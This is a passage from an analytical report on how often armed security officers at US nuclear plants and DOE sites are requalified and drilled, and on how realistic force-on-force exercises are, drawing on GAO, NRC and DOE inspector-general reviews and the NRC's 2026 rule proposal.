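An officer who is medically disqualified because of an injury from approved fitness training or a qualifying run can keep full base pay, without overtime, for up to a year, less any compensation from other sources. An officer can also appeal a medical disqualification to an independent physician and then to DOE's Office of Hearings and Appeals. The Code of Federal Regulations requires the independent physician to consider whether the stated physical requirements for the job are valid. DOE would have a stronger case if it could cite a study supporting those requirements.

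The Department of Energy (2026) proposed in May to attach expiry dates to some of its regulations. Part 1046, which includes the running tests, would expire after five years unless DOE extended it, according to PolicyRisk's *Energy Department Wants Rules to Expire Unless You Notice* (2026), a summary on a website that tracks regulation. Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* reports that DOE had also tried a faster procedure but withdrew it in favour of ordinary public comment. Five years would be long enough to time several hundred officers with and without their equipment before deciding whether to renew the running tests.

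## How often skills must be renewed

Passing a shooting or fitness test is evidence of what an officer could do that day. The officer then stays qualified until the next test is due, on the assumption that the skill will last. Whether an officer is "current" depends only on how recently they passed each test.

The interval between tests is based on an estimate of how quickly skills fade. If it is too long, officers who could no longer pass will fill armed posts. Testing too often takes officers off their posts to demonstrate skills they clearly still have, and the site must pay for the ammunition, instructors and overtime.

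### Intervals and the gaps they allow

Besides shooting, reactor officers practise through tactical response drills, which rehearse part or all of the protective strategy, and force-on-force exercises, which are mock attacks on the site. Everyone on every shift who has a role in defending the plant must take part in both.

| Site | Requirement for armed officers | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power reactor | Weapons qualification, fitness test, written exam | One year |
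| Power reactor | Weapons practice on a range | Four months |
| Power reactor | Tactical response drill | Each quarter |
| Power reactor | Force-on-force exercise | One year |
| DOE site | Weapons qualification | Six months |
| DOE site | Fitness requalification, maintenance training | One year |

Reactor security officers can go longer between renewals than the intervals in the table. Under Section VI of Appendix B, which FindLaw reproduces, a licensee may complete an annual requirement up to three months before or after its scheduled date. The next requirement is still due 12 months after the previous scheduled date. An officer whose shooting test is due every June 1 could therefore take it on March 1 one year and September 1 the next, 18 months apart.

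Fixed dates keep a site from stretching every interval to 18 months. After a September test, the officer must shoot again by the following September. The officer can have another 18-month gap only after taking a test early, so the average interval stays close to 12 months over several years.

Range practice can take place up to five weeks before or after it is due, so two sessions can be about 27 weeks apart. Section VI gives no such window for the quarterly drills. If a plant counts calendar quarters, an officer could drill on January 2 and again on June 29, almost six months later.

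Guards at the Category I fuel factories must requalify "at least every 12 months", with no window, so the older rule is stricter here than the one for reactors. Some leeway is sensible because officers fall ill and bad weather closes ranges, but three months either way is generous. A window of one month either way would cover most disruptions and limit the gap between qualifications to 14 months.

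### How quickly skills fade

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled the results of 53 studies of people who had learned a skill and then stopped using it. The average loss was about 0.1 standard deviations soon after training and about 1.4 after more than a year without practice. If scores follow a bell curve, the larger loss would take an average trainee down to roughly the 8th percentile of the original group.

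Physical skills lasted better than mental ones, and skills judged on speed lasted better than those judged on accuracy. Shooting is physical but depends on accuracy, so these findings do not establish how fast shooting skill fades. They are more worrying for an officer's mental skills, such as recognising a threat, remembering who covers which approach and deciding when to leave a position, which officers practise mainly in drills and exercises.

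Cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) is a useful comparison because most people who learn it rarely or never use it. Studies have repeatedly found that technique deteriorates within months of a course, although a CPR certificate usually lasts two years. None of these studies covered armed officers at nuclear sites, who handle their weapons every shift and get some practice between tests. The findings do suggest that a year is a long time to leave an emergency skill completely unused.

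A simple calculation using the earlier 50-round course, with its pass mark of 40 hits, shows how much depends on the rate of decay. Suppose an officer hits 85 percent of the time when freshly trained and, purely for illustration, that this rate falls by one percentage point for each month without practice.

| Months without practice | Hit rate | Chance of passing one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 88% |
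| 4 | 81% | 65% |
| 6 | 79% | 51% |
| 12 | 73% | 17% |
| 18 | 67% | 3% |

If the hit rate fell only a quarter as fast, it would be 82 percent after a year, and the officer would still have about a 72 percent chance of passing. An annual interval would be defensible in that case, but with the faster decline it would be reckless unless the officer practised in between.

Range practice every four months therefore probably does more to maintain a reactor officer's shooting than the annual test. If each session brought the officer back to 85 percent, the hit rate would fall no lower than 81 percent on the normal schedule and about 79 percent after the longest gap the window allows.

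The timing of practice also affects what a test measures. When officers rehearse a course in the morning and shoot it for the record in the afternoon, their scores measure how well they shoot after a refresher, which they would not have before an attack. A plant could instead score each officer's first attempt at every range session, before any coaching, and record how long ago the officer last fired. This would take a little extra record-keeping, and within a year or two the plant could see how quickly its own officers' skills decline without practice.

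### What the COVID-19 exemptions can show

The pandemic stretched these intervals at working plants. In April 2020 the NRC set up a fast review for licensees that wanted temporary exemptions from parts of Section VI. The agency's web page on the subject, the NRC's *Power Reactor Training and Qualification for Personnel Performing Security Duties*, lists seven areas they could cover:

- on-the-job training
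- medical examinations for the annual physical requalification
- tactical response drills and the licensee's own force-on-force exercises
- annual requalification
- weapons practice on a range
- certification of firearms instructors and armourers
- the test firing of weapons every six months

Each exemption had its own expiry conditions, so the suspension periods varied. The NRC continued the fast reviews beyond December 31, 2020, but by then it wanted licensees to justify the hardship and address the cumulative effect of repeated exemptions. A plant without a confirmed infection could still apply by arguing that it had no access to a range or that its instructors were on guard duty.

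The agency expected the exemptions to cover only people who had already met the relevant requirement. Licensees also had to try to comply first and to adopt measures to limit the harm. A plant that suspended its drills, for example, could hold a tabletop exercise, review lessons from an earlier mock attack, or have officers walk the route they had taken in one. Officers could also go to their usual response positions and work through a scenario by radio, which kept them apart.

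Plants did not have to make up missed quarterly drills, but the NRC expected them to hold any missed annual exercises after the emergency. It did not excuse them from the exercises it ran itself every three years, which it said the Atomic Energy Act required. The agency evidently saw a full exercise as harder to replace than a drill.

The exemptions show that the NRC would accept longer intervals between renewals in an emergency. Its public account gives no shooting scores, failure rates or drill results from before and after the exemptions, so we cannot tell how much skill officers lost. The absence of a successful attack is weak evidence that they kept their skills, because such attacks are extremely rare whatever guards do.

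The pandemic could still have produced good evidence, because some officers must have gone much longer than others without firing a weapon or taking part in a drill. Plants could have compared each officer's last score before the break with the first one after it, and checked whether scores fell more after longer gaps. The comparison would have needed care, because the plants with the longest exemptions may have differed in other ways and some officers would have practised on their own.

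Some older requalification records may already be gone. Section VI requires a plant to keep a requalification record for only three years after a newer one replaces it. If an officer requalified in mid-2021 and again in mid-2022, the plant could have discarded the 2021 record in mid-2025. The NRC should find out which plants still have their older records before it permanently lengthens any requalification intervals.

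### Fewer drills under the 2026 proposal

In June 2026, the NRC proposed keeping the annual shooting tests, along with the three-month window on either side, but relaxing much of the required practice between them (NRC, 2026). The proposal carries out Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The order directed the agency to cut unnecessary burdens in its reactor security rules and respond to "credible risks".

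| Requirement at reactors | Now | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Day, night and tactical shooting tests | Every year | Every year |
| Weapons practice on a range | Every four months | No set interval |
| Tactical response drills for each officer | Four a year | Two a year |
| Force-on-force exercise for each officer | Every year | Every three years |
| Written exams | Pass mark of 80 percent | Not required |
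| On-the-job training for emergency roles | At least 40 hours | Licensee decides |

An officer now takes part in 12 drills and three exercises over three years. The proposal would require two drills a year, and a full exercise could count as one of them, so the minimum over three years would be six events, 60 percent fewer than now. A new officer could work for almost three years before facing a full mock attack.

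Each site would still have to hold at least one full exercise a year. Most of the saving would come from repeating the exercise less often for different shifts. An exercise may use no more armed officers than the security plan provides for, so a plant cannot put its whole force through at once. A plant that runs a separate exercise for each of five shifts now needs 15 exercises in three years and would need five under the proposal.

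The proposed text does not require a plant to spread the two annual drills over the year. If the scheduling window applies to them, an officer could complete both in one week and then not drill again for about 18 months. The NRC could adopt a rule like DOE's, which requires special response teams to space their training over the year.

The change to range practice is unclear. The NRC writes in its explanation that plants would have to provide weapons training often enough to ensure safe handling and the necessary accuracy, but the proposed Section VI contains no such requirement. On the illustrative figures above, an officer who stopped practicing between annual tests would fall to a low of 73 percent instead of 81 percent, while holding the same certificate throughout.

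The proposed changes would also remove the specific eyesight and hearing limits for reactor officers and the minimum age of 21, although an officer would still need a physician's approval and the legal right to possess a gun. Either an instructor or a supervisor could attest to a qualification, whereas the rule now requires both to sign. The general requirement that training resemble real conditions "as closely as practicable" would apply only to drills, exercises and related emergency training.

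The proposed Section VI also omits the sentence that requires officers to demonstrate their skills when an NRC representative asks. The agency's explanation of the Appendix B changes does not mention the omission. The NRC should restore the sentence, because without it inspectors would lose their strongest check on whether officers with up-to-date qualification records still have the skills.

At Category I facilities, the number of required drills and exercises would fall from four a year to at most three. Each shift would take part in at least two drills a year, one of them against a mock adversary, and in one full exercise every three years.

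### The NRC's reasons and the savings

The NRC argues that licensees now have mature training programmes and that their officers have consistently shown the necessary skills. It says full exercises are valuable but take more resources than any other part of the wider programme, which it considers strong enough without everyone taking part each year. Plants would still base drills on realistic targets and the official threat, and would still have to correct any weaknesses they found.

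Officers earned their good record while drilling four times a year, so the record is evidence that four drills are enough but cannot show that two would be. The NRC's *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009) drew on evaluations of mock attacks. The agency could use such evaluations again to compare officers who had drilled recently with those who had not, but the proposal includes no such comparison.

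Its reasoning is better on exams and training hours. A written exam is only one way to find out what an officer knows, and a practical test may be better. Forty hours of training can be too many for an experienced transfer and too few for a recruit. A plant could replace either fixed requirement with a direct test of the skill, but cutting practice removes part of what produces the skill.

The agency estimates that the whole rule would save $561 million over 30 years at a discount rate of 7 percent, or $1.01 billion at 3 percent. The lower rate gives a larger total because it reduces the value of later savings by less. These totals are equivalent to $45.2 million and $51.8 million a year, respectively. Almost all the savings would go to industry, and $3.4 million of the $561 million would go to the NRC.

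These figures also cover drug testing, fatigue rules, spent fuel storage and classified information. Nuclear News' *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (2026) calls the 253-page package an "omnibus". The figures therefore do not isolate the savings from the cut in drills, and weighing those savings against the risk would require a separate estimate.

The NRC published the proposal on June 26, 2026, and gave the public until July 27 to comment. The NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) shows that in February the agency planned to issue the final rule on November 23. By September the target had moved to January 12, 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). If the agency keeps to that date and to its proposed lead times, the rule will take effect in February 2027, with compliance due in July. Existing plants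 that meet the current rule could continue without changes.

### Reactors without a track record

The NRC justifies fewer drills mainly by the record of the existing fleet, but a new reactor has no such record. The proposal would apply the lower frequencies to all licensees. The NRC acknowledges this problem and asked the public whether to limit the changes to licensees that meet certain criteria, and what those criteria should be.

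A new plant should drill its security officers frequently in its first years. It may have to recruit most of its force at once, which would leave few veterans to correct newcomers' mistakes, and its protective strategy would be untested. Frequent drills are likely to expose the most problems during this period, when fixing them costs the least.

A sensible rule would start every new site on quarterly drills and annual exercises for each officer. The site could move to the longer intervals after about three years in which unannounced tests showed that its officers kept their skills between drills. A major change to the protective strategy should restart the three-year period. The same condition could apply to old plants, because a long operating history is weak evidence that the current officers keep their skills.

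Some new designs could reasonably be exempted on other grounds. Under the proposal, a licensee would look for "achievable" target sets, meaning those that attackers within the official threat could destroy and whose loss would release radiation above set limits. A licensee that found none, without relying on guards, operators or alarms, would be exempt from most of the physical security rule, including its training plan. If a reactor is that safe, its owner has little need for armed officers. But this argument depends on the reactor's design and does not justify fewer drills at a plant that does need armed officers.

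### Plant owners and the Union of Concerned Scientists

Plant owners have clear reasons to like the proposal. Every full exercise takes officers away from normal shifts, requires a trained adversary team and controllers, and has to fit around a working reactor. Repeating it for each shift every year may teach experienced officers little. If owners could choose, they might get more from short drills aimed at weaknesses they had found than from another full exercise held to meet a quota.

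Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, argued more broadly in the agency's announcement that the rules reflected the threats and technologies of the past. That is a good reason to delete a list of equipment from the 1970s, but it has little bearing on how often officers should drill, because people forget skills at much the same rate whatever weapons their opponents carry.

Edwin Lyman, director of nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, objects more to the rule's effect on the size and purpose of the guard force than to its training schedule. He argues that the new performance objective would allow attacks to release more radiation than the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. He also says plants could dismiss their armed responders and rely on local police, who have other priorities and less suitable training. The NRC would require plants to get the Commission's approval before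 relying solely on outside forces, which Lyman's statement does not mention. The proposal would also remove the current minimum of ten armed responders at each reactor site.

The group welcomes the package's stronger protection for certain fuels that terrorists might use in a bomb. But it sees the proposal as part of a longer retreat. In its post on the NRC's approach since September 11, it argues that industry pressure has led the agency to undo some of the improvements it made after the attacks.

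Neither Lyman nor the NRC offers data on how much skill officers lose between drills, so their dispute doesn't settle how often skills must be renewed. Lyman's concern about oversight is still relevant to that question. He points out that the agency recently abolished the office it created after September 11 to handle nuclear security. The commissioners have also decided to phase out NRC-led force-on-force exercises by 2028, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Licensees will run the exercises instead, and the NRC will observe.

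If officers' skills slipped under the longer intervals, the first signs would appear mostly in the plants' own tests. The proposal would let licensees use performance data to decide how often officers need weapons training, which is a good idea if licensees record the data honestly and the NRC can see them. A plant that wants to practise less often should first have to show the NRC how its officers scored in unannounced shooting tests or drills at the end of the longest gap it proposes.

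## Realism in drills and force-on-force exercises

Officers can complete every drill on schedule and still be unprepared if the drills bear little resemblance to an attack. Some drills are deliberately modest. Officers may talk through the protective strategy over a model of the site, or be timed as they move to their positions. A force-on-force exercise is more ambitious because it tests the whole strategy against people who are trying to defeat it. It is also easy to distort, because many of its safety precautions give the defenders information they would not have in a real attack.

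### The parts of realism

Realism has at least six parts, and an exercise can do well on one and badly on another. The table lists the requirements for reactors from Section VI of Appendix B and the NRC's 2021 revision of its training guide.

| Part of realism | Requirement or guidance | Why full realism is out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | Planners keep the scenario confidential, and players may not gather intelligence beforehand | The plant needs a second guard force on duty and has to warn its workers |
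| Capable attackers | Mock attackers replicate the official threat "as closely as possible" | They cannot set off real explosives or hurt anyone |
| Credible gunfire | Controllers decide which shots hit, often with the help of laser gear | Live ammunition could kill people or damage the plant |
| Real ground and light | Conditions match the site's "as closely as practicable", at the right time of day if possible | The control room, radiation areas and sensitive equipment may be off limits |
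| Normal staffing | The site uses no more defenders than its security plan lists | The players are not the officers guarding the plant that night |
| Independent scoring | Trained controllers observe, and a written critique follows | Controllers have to know the site and the scenario, so the licensee usually supplies them |

An artificiality is any feature of an exercise that would be absent in a real attack. The guide advises licensees to minimize artificialities and plan for those they cannot avoid. One example is the announcement "this is a drill", which controllers should transmit immediately before the first move. This helps keep people from reaching for real guns, but it also alerts the defenders that something is about to happen.

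Section VI requires each scenario to use a unique target set, so that a site can't keep rehearsing the defence of the same equipment. The guide suggests choosing the sets that are hardest to protect, such as those with few components close together. These aims conflict slightly, because a site that always chose the sets that are hardest to protect would never practise defending the others.

The guide is stricter about the fitness of mock attackers than that of defenders. Mock attackers should be able to meet the running times in DOE's advanced standard, whereas no national standard sets a running time for reactor officers. Mock attackers should also be at least 80 percent accurate with every type of weapon they might use in an exercise.

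### An exercise from planning to critique

To prepare for a force-on-force exercise, planners choose a target set, write the scenario and draw up instructions for the controllers, including how to handle each artificiality. They also appoint an "insider", an employee who gives the mock attackers information that a disloyal worker might reveal. The attackers then get time to plan and rehearse. They are supposed to know only what they learn from the insider and from public tours, which is difficult to ensure when they work at the plant, as they often do when a licensee runs its own exercise.

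On the night of a force-on-force exercise, a separate group of officers with live weapons protects the plant, while the players carry marked training weapons. The lead controller checks the radios, gets the agreement of the on-duty security supervisor and the plant's shift manager, and starts the exercise. The mock attackers begin at the first point where the site's security could detect them. At a fence or door, they must spend as long as a real breach would take.

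Most of the shooting is simulated with the Multiple Integrated Laser Engagement System (MILES), which the US military also uses. A transmitter on each weapon sends out a laser pulse, and sensors on each player sound an alarm when a pulse hits them. A player who is "dead" must stop moving, firing and using the radio. Controllers make the final rulings because the equipment has limits. For example, a leafy bush can block a laser but not a bullet, and the laser cannot simulate the effects of a grenade.

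The exercise ends when the defenders have stopped every attacker, the attackers have destroyed a complete target set or given up, or the lead controller calls a halt. The defenders succeed if they stop the attack before losing a complete target set. Their casualties do not count against them, so a site could lose most of its officers and still succeed.

Before the group critique, the players can write down what they did, which is sensible because people's memories start to agree once they have heard each other's accounts. Each player who was in a gunfight and the controller then describe the distance, the number of rounds, how many seconds it took, and whether the chance of stopping the target was high, medium or low. A controller who disagrees with the player must explain why. If a weakness reduces the strategy's effectiveness, the licensee must record it in its corrective action programme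 and fix it.

### What 80 early evaluations found

Before 2001, NRC exercises fell short of realism in nearly every respect. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003) examined reports on 80 evaluations held between 1991 and 2001, each consisting of several mock attacks. It found that the NRC tested each plant about once every eight years.

Plants got up to 12 months' notice so that they could assemble the second guard force, but many also used it to strengthen their defences. In at least 45 of the 80 evaluations, the plant had added guards, barriers or defensive positions, or given its officers extra training. Ten of those 45 plants (22 percent) lost at least one mock attack, compared with 19 (54 percent) of the 35 that relied on what their security plans specified.

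If preparation made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. The plants chose whether to prepare, so the gap may partly reflect other differences between them. The reports also understated the amount of preparation. They recorded extra guards at only 11 plants, but an NRC official told GAO that 52 of the first 55 evaluations had used them, with an average of 80 percent more guards than the plan required. If the official was right, at most 28 of the 80 evaluations had normal staffing, and at least seven of the 35 supposedly unprepared plants had extra guards too. The true effect of preparation could therefore be larger than the measured gap.

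Once the inspectors left, a plant could legally remove the defences it had added for the evaluation, because those additions were not in its security plan. If it did, the evaluation results no longer reflected the plant's actual defences.

The attackers were off-duty guards, guards from other companies' plants, and managers, some of whom had little training even in defence. Both sides generally carried rubber guns. In one exercise, the controllers reported that they could not tell when anyone had fired or whether a shot had hit. In seven of the 80 evaluations, the NRC found that guards misunderstood or misapplied its guidance on deadly force.

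The NRC also never used every capability in the official threat in its exercises. The official in charge explained that the exercises would otherwise have been too rigorous, the attackers would have won too often, and the programme might have been abolished. This is the most serious shortcoming, because making a test easier to keep the failure rate tolerable largely determines the result in advance.

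After an exercise, the NRC took an average of 98 days to issue a report, against a goal of 30 to 45, and then gave plants an average of 51 days to make permanent repairs. Nearly five months could therefore pass between finding a weakness and permanently fixing it, although plants had to put temporary protection in place for severe weaknesses.

DOE's approach was better in several respects. It held exercises every year at each site, used laser gear, and tested sites against the full official threat and often a greater one. The mock attackers came from guard forces across the department and trained in offensive tactics. DOE also gave sites up to a year's notice, but any improvement a site made for the exercise had to become part of its security plan, and inspectors went back to check.

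The NRC complained, correctly, that GAO's review was "of a historical nature", but the agency had suspended the programme after September 11 and had no permanent successor for GAO to review. In November 2000 it had already banned extra guards and barriers in its evaluations, though only eight took place under the ban. After pilot exercises, it launched a new programme in November 2004 that inspected plants every three years, used laser gear and trained attackers, and tested plants against the full official threat. These changes answered most of GAO's criticisms of the exercises.

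### The redesigned exercises

GAO staff then watched three of the new inspections at two sites. GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) reported that the programme had improved significantly, but that defenders could still learn too much about the exercises.

The NRC now gave 8 to 12 weeks' notice, but it followed the same timetable for day and night attacks in every inspection GAO saw. The attackers usually moved soon after the agreed period began, so defenders could guess roughly when to expect them. During a safety walk-through at one inspection, an employee made gestures that might have revealed that evening's targets. At another, officers could see the attackers getting into position inside the fence. Many people also had access to the scenarios after signing a nondisclosure form.

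Scoring was also uneven. One site used volunteers with no security background as controllers, while another used security professionals. At the first site, the attackers entered the protected area in all three mock attacks and reached their targets in two. In those two, it was unclear whether the defenders had "killed" them first, partly because the laser gear was faulty and the controllers were poorly trained. The NRC concluded that it could not validate the site's strategy in those two attacks and ordered another inspection.

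The licensee told GAO that it spent $37 million on improvements over the next six months. It raised its ground-level firing positions, demolished buildings that could have hidden attackers, and placed more officers near vital equipment. The NRC judged that the site defended itself adequately in the second inspection. The laser gear worked better than in the first inspection and showed that several officers had fired at attackers who were out of range, which rubber guns would not have revealed.

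If the defenders stopped the attackers at the outer fence, the exercise ended and the officers inside the buildings had nothing to do. Officials at the Nuclear Energy Institute told GAO that inspections would be more valuable if attackers could continue through each layer of defence. The NRC thought the idea worth considering but had not worked out how to do it. One way would be to record the result when the attackers lose, then let them continue in a training drill, which would give the officers inside some practice without affecting the score.

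GAO recommended that the NRC keep looking for artificialities to remove. The NRC neither agreed nor disagreed, but by then it had improved its feedback to licensees, revised the safety walk-through and told inspectors to watch for signs that defenders knew the scenario. The institute had also written guidelines and set up a workshop for controllers. Under the NRC's current guide, controllers should complete initial or refresher training within the 12 months before an annual exercise.

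### Who plays the attackers

Mock attackers need tactical skill, security clearance and some knowledge of how plants work, and the people who have all three mostly work in the industry. In 2004, the NRC left it to the Nuclear Energy Institute to set up a permanent team of attackers. The institute chose a company that supplied guards to about half the sites the team would test. Testifying for GAO before a House subcommittee, Wells (2004, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission*) said that this relationship raised questions about the team's independence.

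The objection to using a guard company's employees as mock attackers applies even if no one cheats. If they win at a site their own company guards, they embarrass their employer and may lose it a contract. At a competitor's site, they have an incentive to win. Attackers make dozens of small decisions about how hard to press, and no controller could tell an honest mistake from a lack of effort.

In the team's favour, experienced guards know where defences tend to be weak, and a permanent, properly trained team was far better than the managers and off-duty guards it replaced. DOE draws attackers from all its sites, which spreads the conflict of interest among several employers but does not eliminate it. Military personnel would be more independent but would need time to learn how a reactor works.

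In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress required force-on-force exercises at least every three years that simulate the official threat "to the maximum extent practicable". The Act also requires the NRC to mitigate any conflict of interest that could influence the results, but lets the agency decide what is necessary. Advisers from US Special Operations Command now bring some outside expertise to NRC exercises.

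Another difficulty for the company in Wells's testimony was that its guards had recently been the focus of a DOE investigation into this kind of test.

### The test at Y-12

On June 26, 2003, the Y-12 weapons plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, tested its guards against four attack scenarios. Computer simulations had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two of them. The guards won all four, and DOE's site manager became suspicious.

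Two of the defenders watched computer simulations of all four scenarios the day before the performance test, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004). They denied that this had influenced their actions or the directions they gave others. But the simulations showed which early events would identify each scenario, so a defender who had seen them could have recognised which attack was beginning. The inspectors considered the test results tainted and unreliable.

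The leak also defeated the test's main purpose, which was to obtain realistic data for the site's security plan. Live tests at Y-12 cost $50,000 to $85,000 each, so the site ran most scenarios on a computer and used a few live tests to check the simulations. After the leak, nobody could tell how much of the difference between the simulated and live results came from an overly pessimistic simulation and how much from an unfair live test.

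The inspectors interviewed more than 30 current and former officers and supervisors. Several described a pattern, going back to the mid-1980s and spanning several contractors, in which managers told defenders which building and wall the attackers would target, swapped in stronger officers, and kept six or seven extra armed people on standby. Players had allegedly disabled their laser gear by removing or reversing the batteries, or by covering the sensors with tape, mud or Vaseline.

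These older allegations rest on testimony alone, which the DOE Office of Inspector General found credible and compelling but had no documents to support or refute. Two employees of the contractor, Wackenhut Services, denied passing on controlled information. They said that training naturally concentrated on the site's most vulnerable areas, which tests also targeted, so a colleague might have mistaken ordinary preparation for a leak. This explanation is plausible for some of the claims, but it does not account for the allegation that batteries were put in backwards. One of the two did say, however, that someone had been caught tampering years earlier and that this had led to corrective action.

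Some remedies were already in place. After learning about the standby officers in late 2000 or 2001, Wackenhut had begun taking a "snapshot" of where officers were at a given moment and starting exercises from those positions. Oak Ridge had also bought laser gear in 2000 that could reconstruct each player's actions and expose some kinds of tampering, but nobody had run that reconstruction for either of the two tests the inspectors reviewed.

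Wackenhut's staff had also helped plan the tests that its guards then took. The inspectors recommended that DOE reconsider this arrangement, add barriers between planners and defenders, and take the findings into account when setting the contractor's fee. The National Nuclear Security Administration agreed with all the recommendations and reported corrective actions it had started or planned. These actions evidently did not end the problem, because test materials were compromised again at Y-12 in 2012.

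### When the defenders know the week

Even without a leak, defenders usually know roughly when an exercise will take place, because the site cannot hide the preparations from them. It has to schedule a second guard force, bring in mock attackers and controllers, fit laser gear and keep the reactor safe.

In the weeks before an exercise, a site can repair its cameras, rehearse its weakest positions and make sure its officers are rested. These steps improve security, but most of the improvement is temporary. A win therefore shows that the site can defend itself when it is prepared. The result could be quite different on an ordinary night, with two cameras awaiting repair and half the shift on overtime.

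A loss in an announced exercise is more informative than a win, because a site that loses after two months' warning would probably do no better without it. For example, a site that would win 90 percent of the time when prepared, but only 60 percent of the time on an ordinary night, would have an 81 percent chance (0.9²) of winning two announced exercises. The 60 percent figure could not be inferred from those wins.

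Regulators can still keep much about an exercise secret. The NRC could announce a two-week window and pick the night at random, then have the mock attackers wait several hours on some nights so that the defenders become less alert. It could also choose the participating officers at random from the roster that day, so that a site couldn't field its best shift. These measures would cost more in overtime, but they would restore some of the surprise without making anyone less safe.

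Smaller tests need much less warning and can be run without firing weapons. An inspector can arrive unannounced, compare the number of officers on duty with the plan, and time a few of them as they move to their positions. If officers take 90 seconds in an exercise but three minutes in an unannounced test, the exercise overstates how quickly they would respond, whatever its score.

### What the 2025 results can show

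The latest annual results of force-on-force inspections went to Congress in June 2026. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission held 18 of these inspections in 2025, one at a Category I facility. It cancelled three exercises and completed 33, of which it rated 30 effective, one marginal and two ineffective.

That is a success rate of 91 percent if the marginal exercise counts as a failure. With only 33 exercises, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 76 to 98 percent. The average can also hide differences between sites that matter to people living nearby. It would be 91 percent if every site won 91 percent of the time, or if 82 percent of sites always won and the other 18 percent won only half the time.

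Individual results are not conclusive, because a site normally has just two of these exercises in three years. A site that wins half the time has a 25 percent chance of winning both, and even one that wins 70 percent of the time has a 49 percent chance.

The calculation, done in reverse, gives the lowest true success rate reasonably consistent with a site winning n exercises in a row. This is the rate r at which such a run would happen 5 percent of the time, so rⁿ = 0.05 and r = 0.05^(1/n). The last column of the table assumes two exercises every three years.

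| Wins in a row | Lowest plausible success rate | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22% | 3 |
| 6 | 61% | 9 |
| 10 | 74% | 15 |
| 29 | 90% | About 44 |
| 59 | 95% | About 89 |

A site could therefore win two exercises even if it would lose more than three attacks out of four. Such a weak site is unlikely, given everything else inspectors check, but the exercises alone do not rule it out. To show a 90 percent success rate with the usual level of confidence, a site would need 29 wins in a row, which would take longer than the original 40-year licences of many reactors.

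The calculation treats exercises as independent and the site as unchanging. But two exercises in the same week share officers, attackers and weather, so the second adds less information than the first. And if a site has since spent $37 million on its defences, its earlier results do not measure how well it is defended now.

Disruption to the plant and the shortage of trained attackers probably limit the sample size more than cost does. At the prices Y-12 paid in 2003, 29 tests would have cost roughly $1.5 million to $2.5 million, much less than that one licensee spent on repairs. Reactor exercises may cost more.

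The exercises that licensees run themselves could help. The five-shift plant in the earlier example would have 17 results in three years, including the NRC's two. Winning all 17 would raise the lowest plausible success rate to about 84 percent. Under the 2026 proposal, the plant could have as few as seven results, and winning all seven would put that rate at only 65 percent. These figures generously assume that licensees test themselves as hard as the NRC would.

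Exercises are much better at finding faults than at measuring success rates. A single loss can reveal a blind camera or a position with no view of the fence, which the site can fix without knowing how often it would win over many exercises. But two exercises can easily miss a fault. If a site had a serious weakness on one of five likely attack routes, two exercises on different routes would have a 40 percent chance of testing the weak one. This is a good reason to vary the targets and to treat a win as only weak evidence that the site is well defended.

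A single loss in an exercise is weak evidence of how often a site would lose, and the NRC's penalties partly reflect this uncertainty. When a reactor site fails to stop a mock attack, the agency normally issues a "Green" finding, its least serious rating. Fixing the cause of the loss matters more than the penalty, and GAO reported that inspectors stayed until a site had corrected a problem or put a temporary measure in place.

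### The 2026 overhaul

On January 1, 2026, the NRC cut the number of exercises it leads at each site from two every three years to one, and added closer observation of one that the licensee runs. A month later, *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026), a paper from the agency's executive director for operations to the commissioners, proposed a single visit with two exercises instead.

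King argued that a single exercise might end quickly, test only one line of attack and involve few of the defenders. Artificialities would also affect the result more, and if something went wrong the inspectors would have to come back. Two exercises are also a better test because a weak site is less likely to win both than to win one.

Other parts of the paper would make the exercises easier to predict or less demanding. Licensees could take a larger role in writing the scenarios. The NRC staff also told the commissioners that it would introduce a scoring system to limit how many features of the official threat a single scenario could combine. Industry was developing the system, and the staff would evaluate it before using it. The staff also said it would stop testing certain tactics in the usual way because they were impractical to simulate and could be unfair to one side.

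A common scale of difficulty is a good idea because, without one, a win against a simple attack looks the same as a win against a hard one, and sites can reasonably complain that some drew tougher scenarios. But the NRC could use the scale to report difficulty without limiting it. A limit written by the companies being tested is uncomfortably close to the 1990s practice of leaving out capabilities that would have made attackers win too often. Real attackers may use any combination of capabilities they can manage, and the Act requires the exercises to simulate the official threat as fully as practicable.

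The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports that its commissioners adopted many of the staff's recommendations for the wider inspection programme, and that most of the changes are due to take effect on July 1, 2026.

The decision to let licensees take over the exercises by 2028 revives, in a stronger form, the 2004 dispute over whether the attackers were independent. Under the new system, the licensee could supply the attackers, the controllers and much of the scenario as well as the defenders. Observers can spot a controller's bad call much more easily than an attack that was not ambitious enough. The NRC should at least keep choosing the target set, disclose it to the attackers as late as safety allows, and decide the result itself. It should also require some of the attackers to come from outside the licensee and its guard contractor.

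### No real assault to compare

A record of real attacks would be the best check on exercise results, but no useful record exists. Neither GAO review describes an organised armed assault on a US nuclear plant. The planners of the September 11 attacks considered nuclear plants as targets, but in 2006 NRC and intelligence officials told GAO that they knew of no specific plans to attack one.

On February 7, 1993, a man drove through a gate at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and crashed through a roll-up door into the turbine area. According to Wells, he disrupted operations for four hours before he was caught. The NRC responded by adding vehicle bombs to the official threat, citing both this intrusion and the first World Trade Center bombing. On July 28, 2012, three peace activists cut their way into Y-12. *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (Friedman, 2012) recounts that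 DOE then ordered a comprehensive inspection of the site's security organisation.

Both cases tested how guards react to an intruder when they have no reason to expect one, which announced exercises mostly leave out. Neither case shows how officers would fare in a gunfight with a trained team.

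## Training recorded and training received

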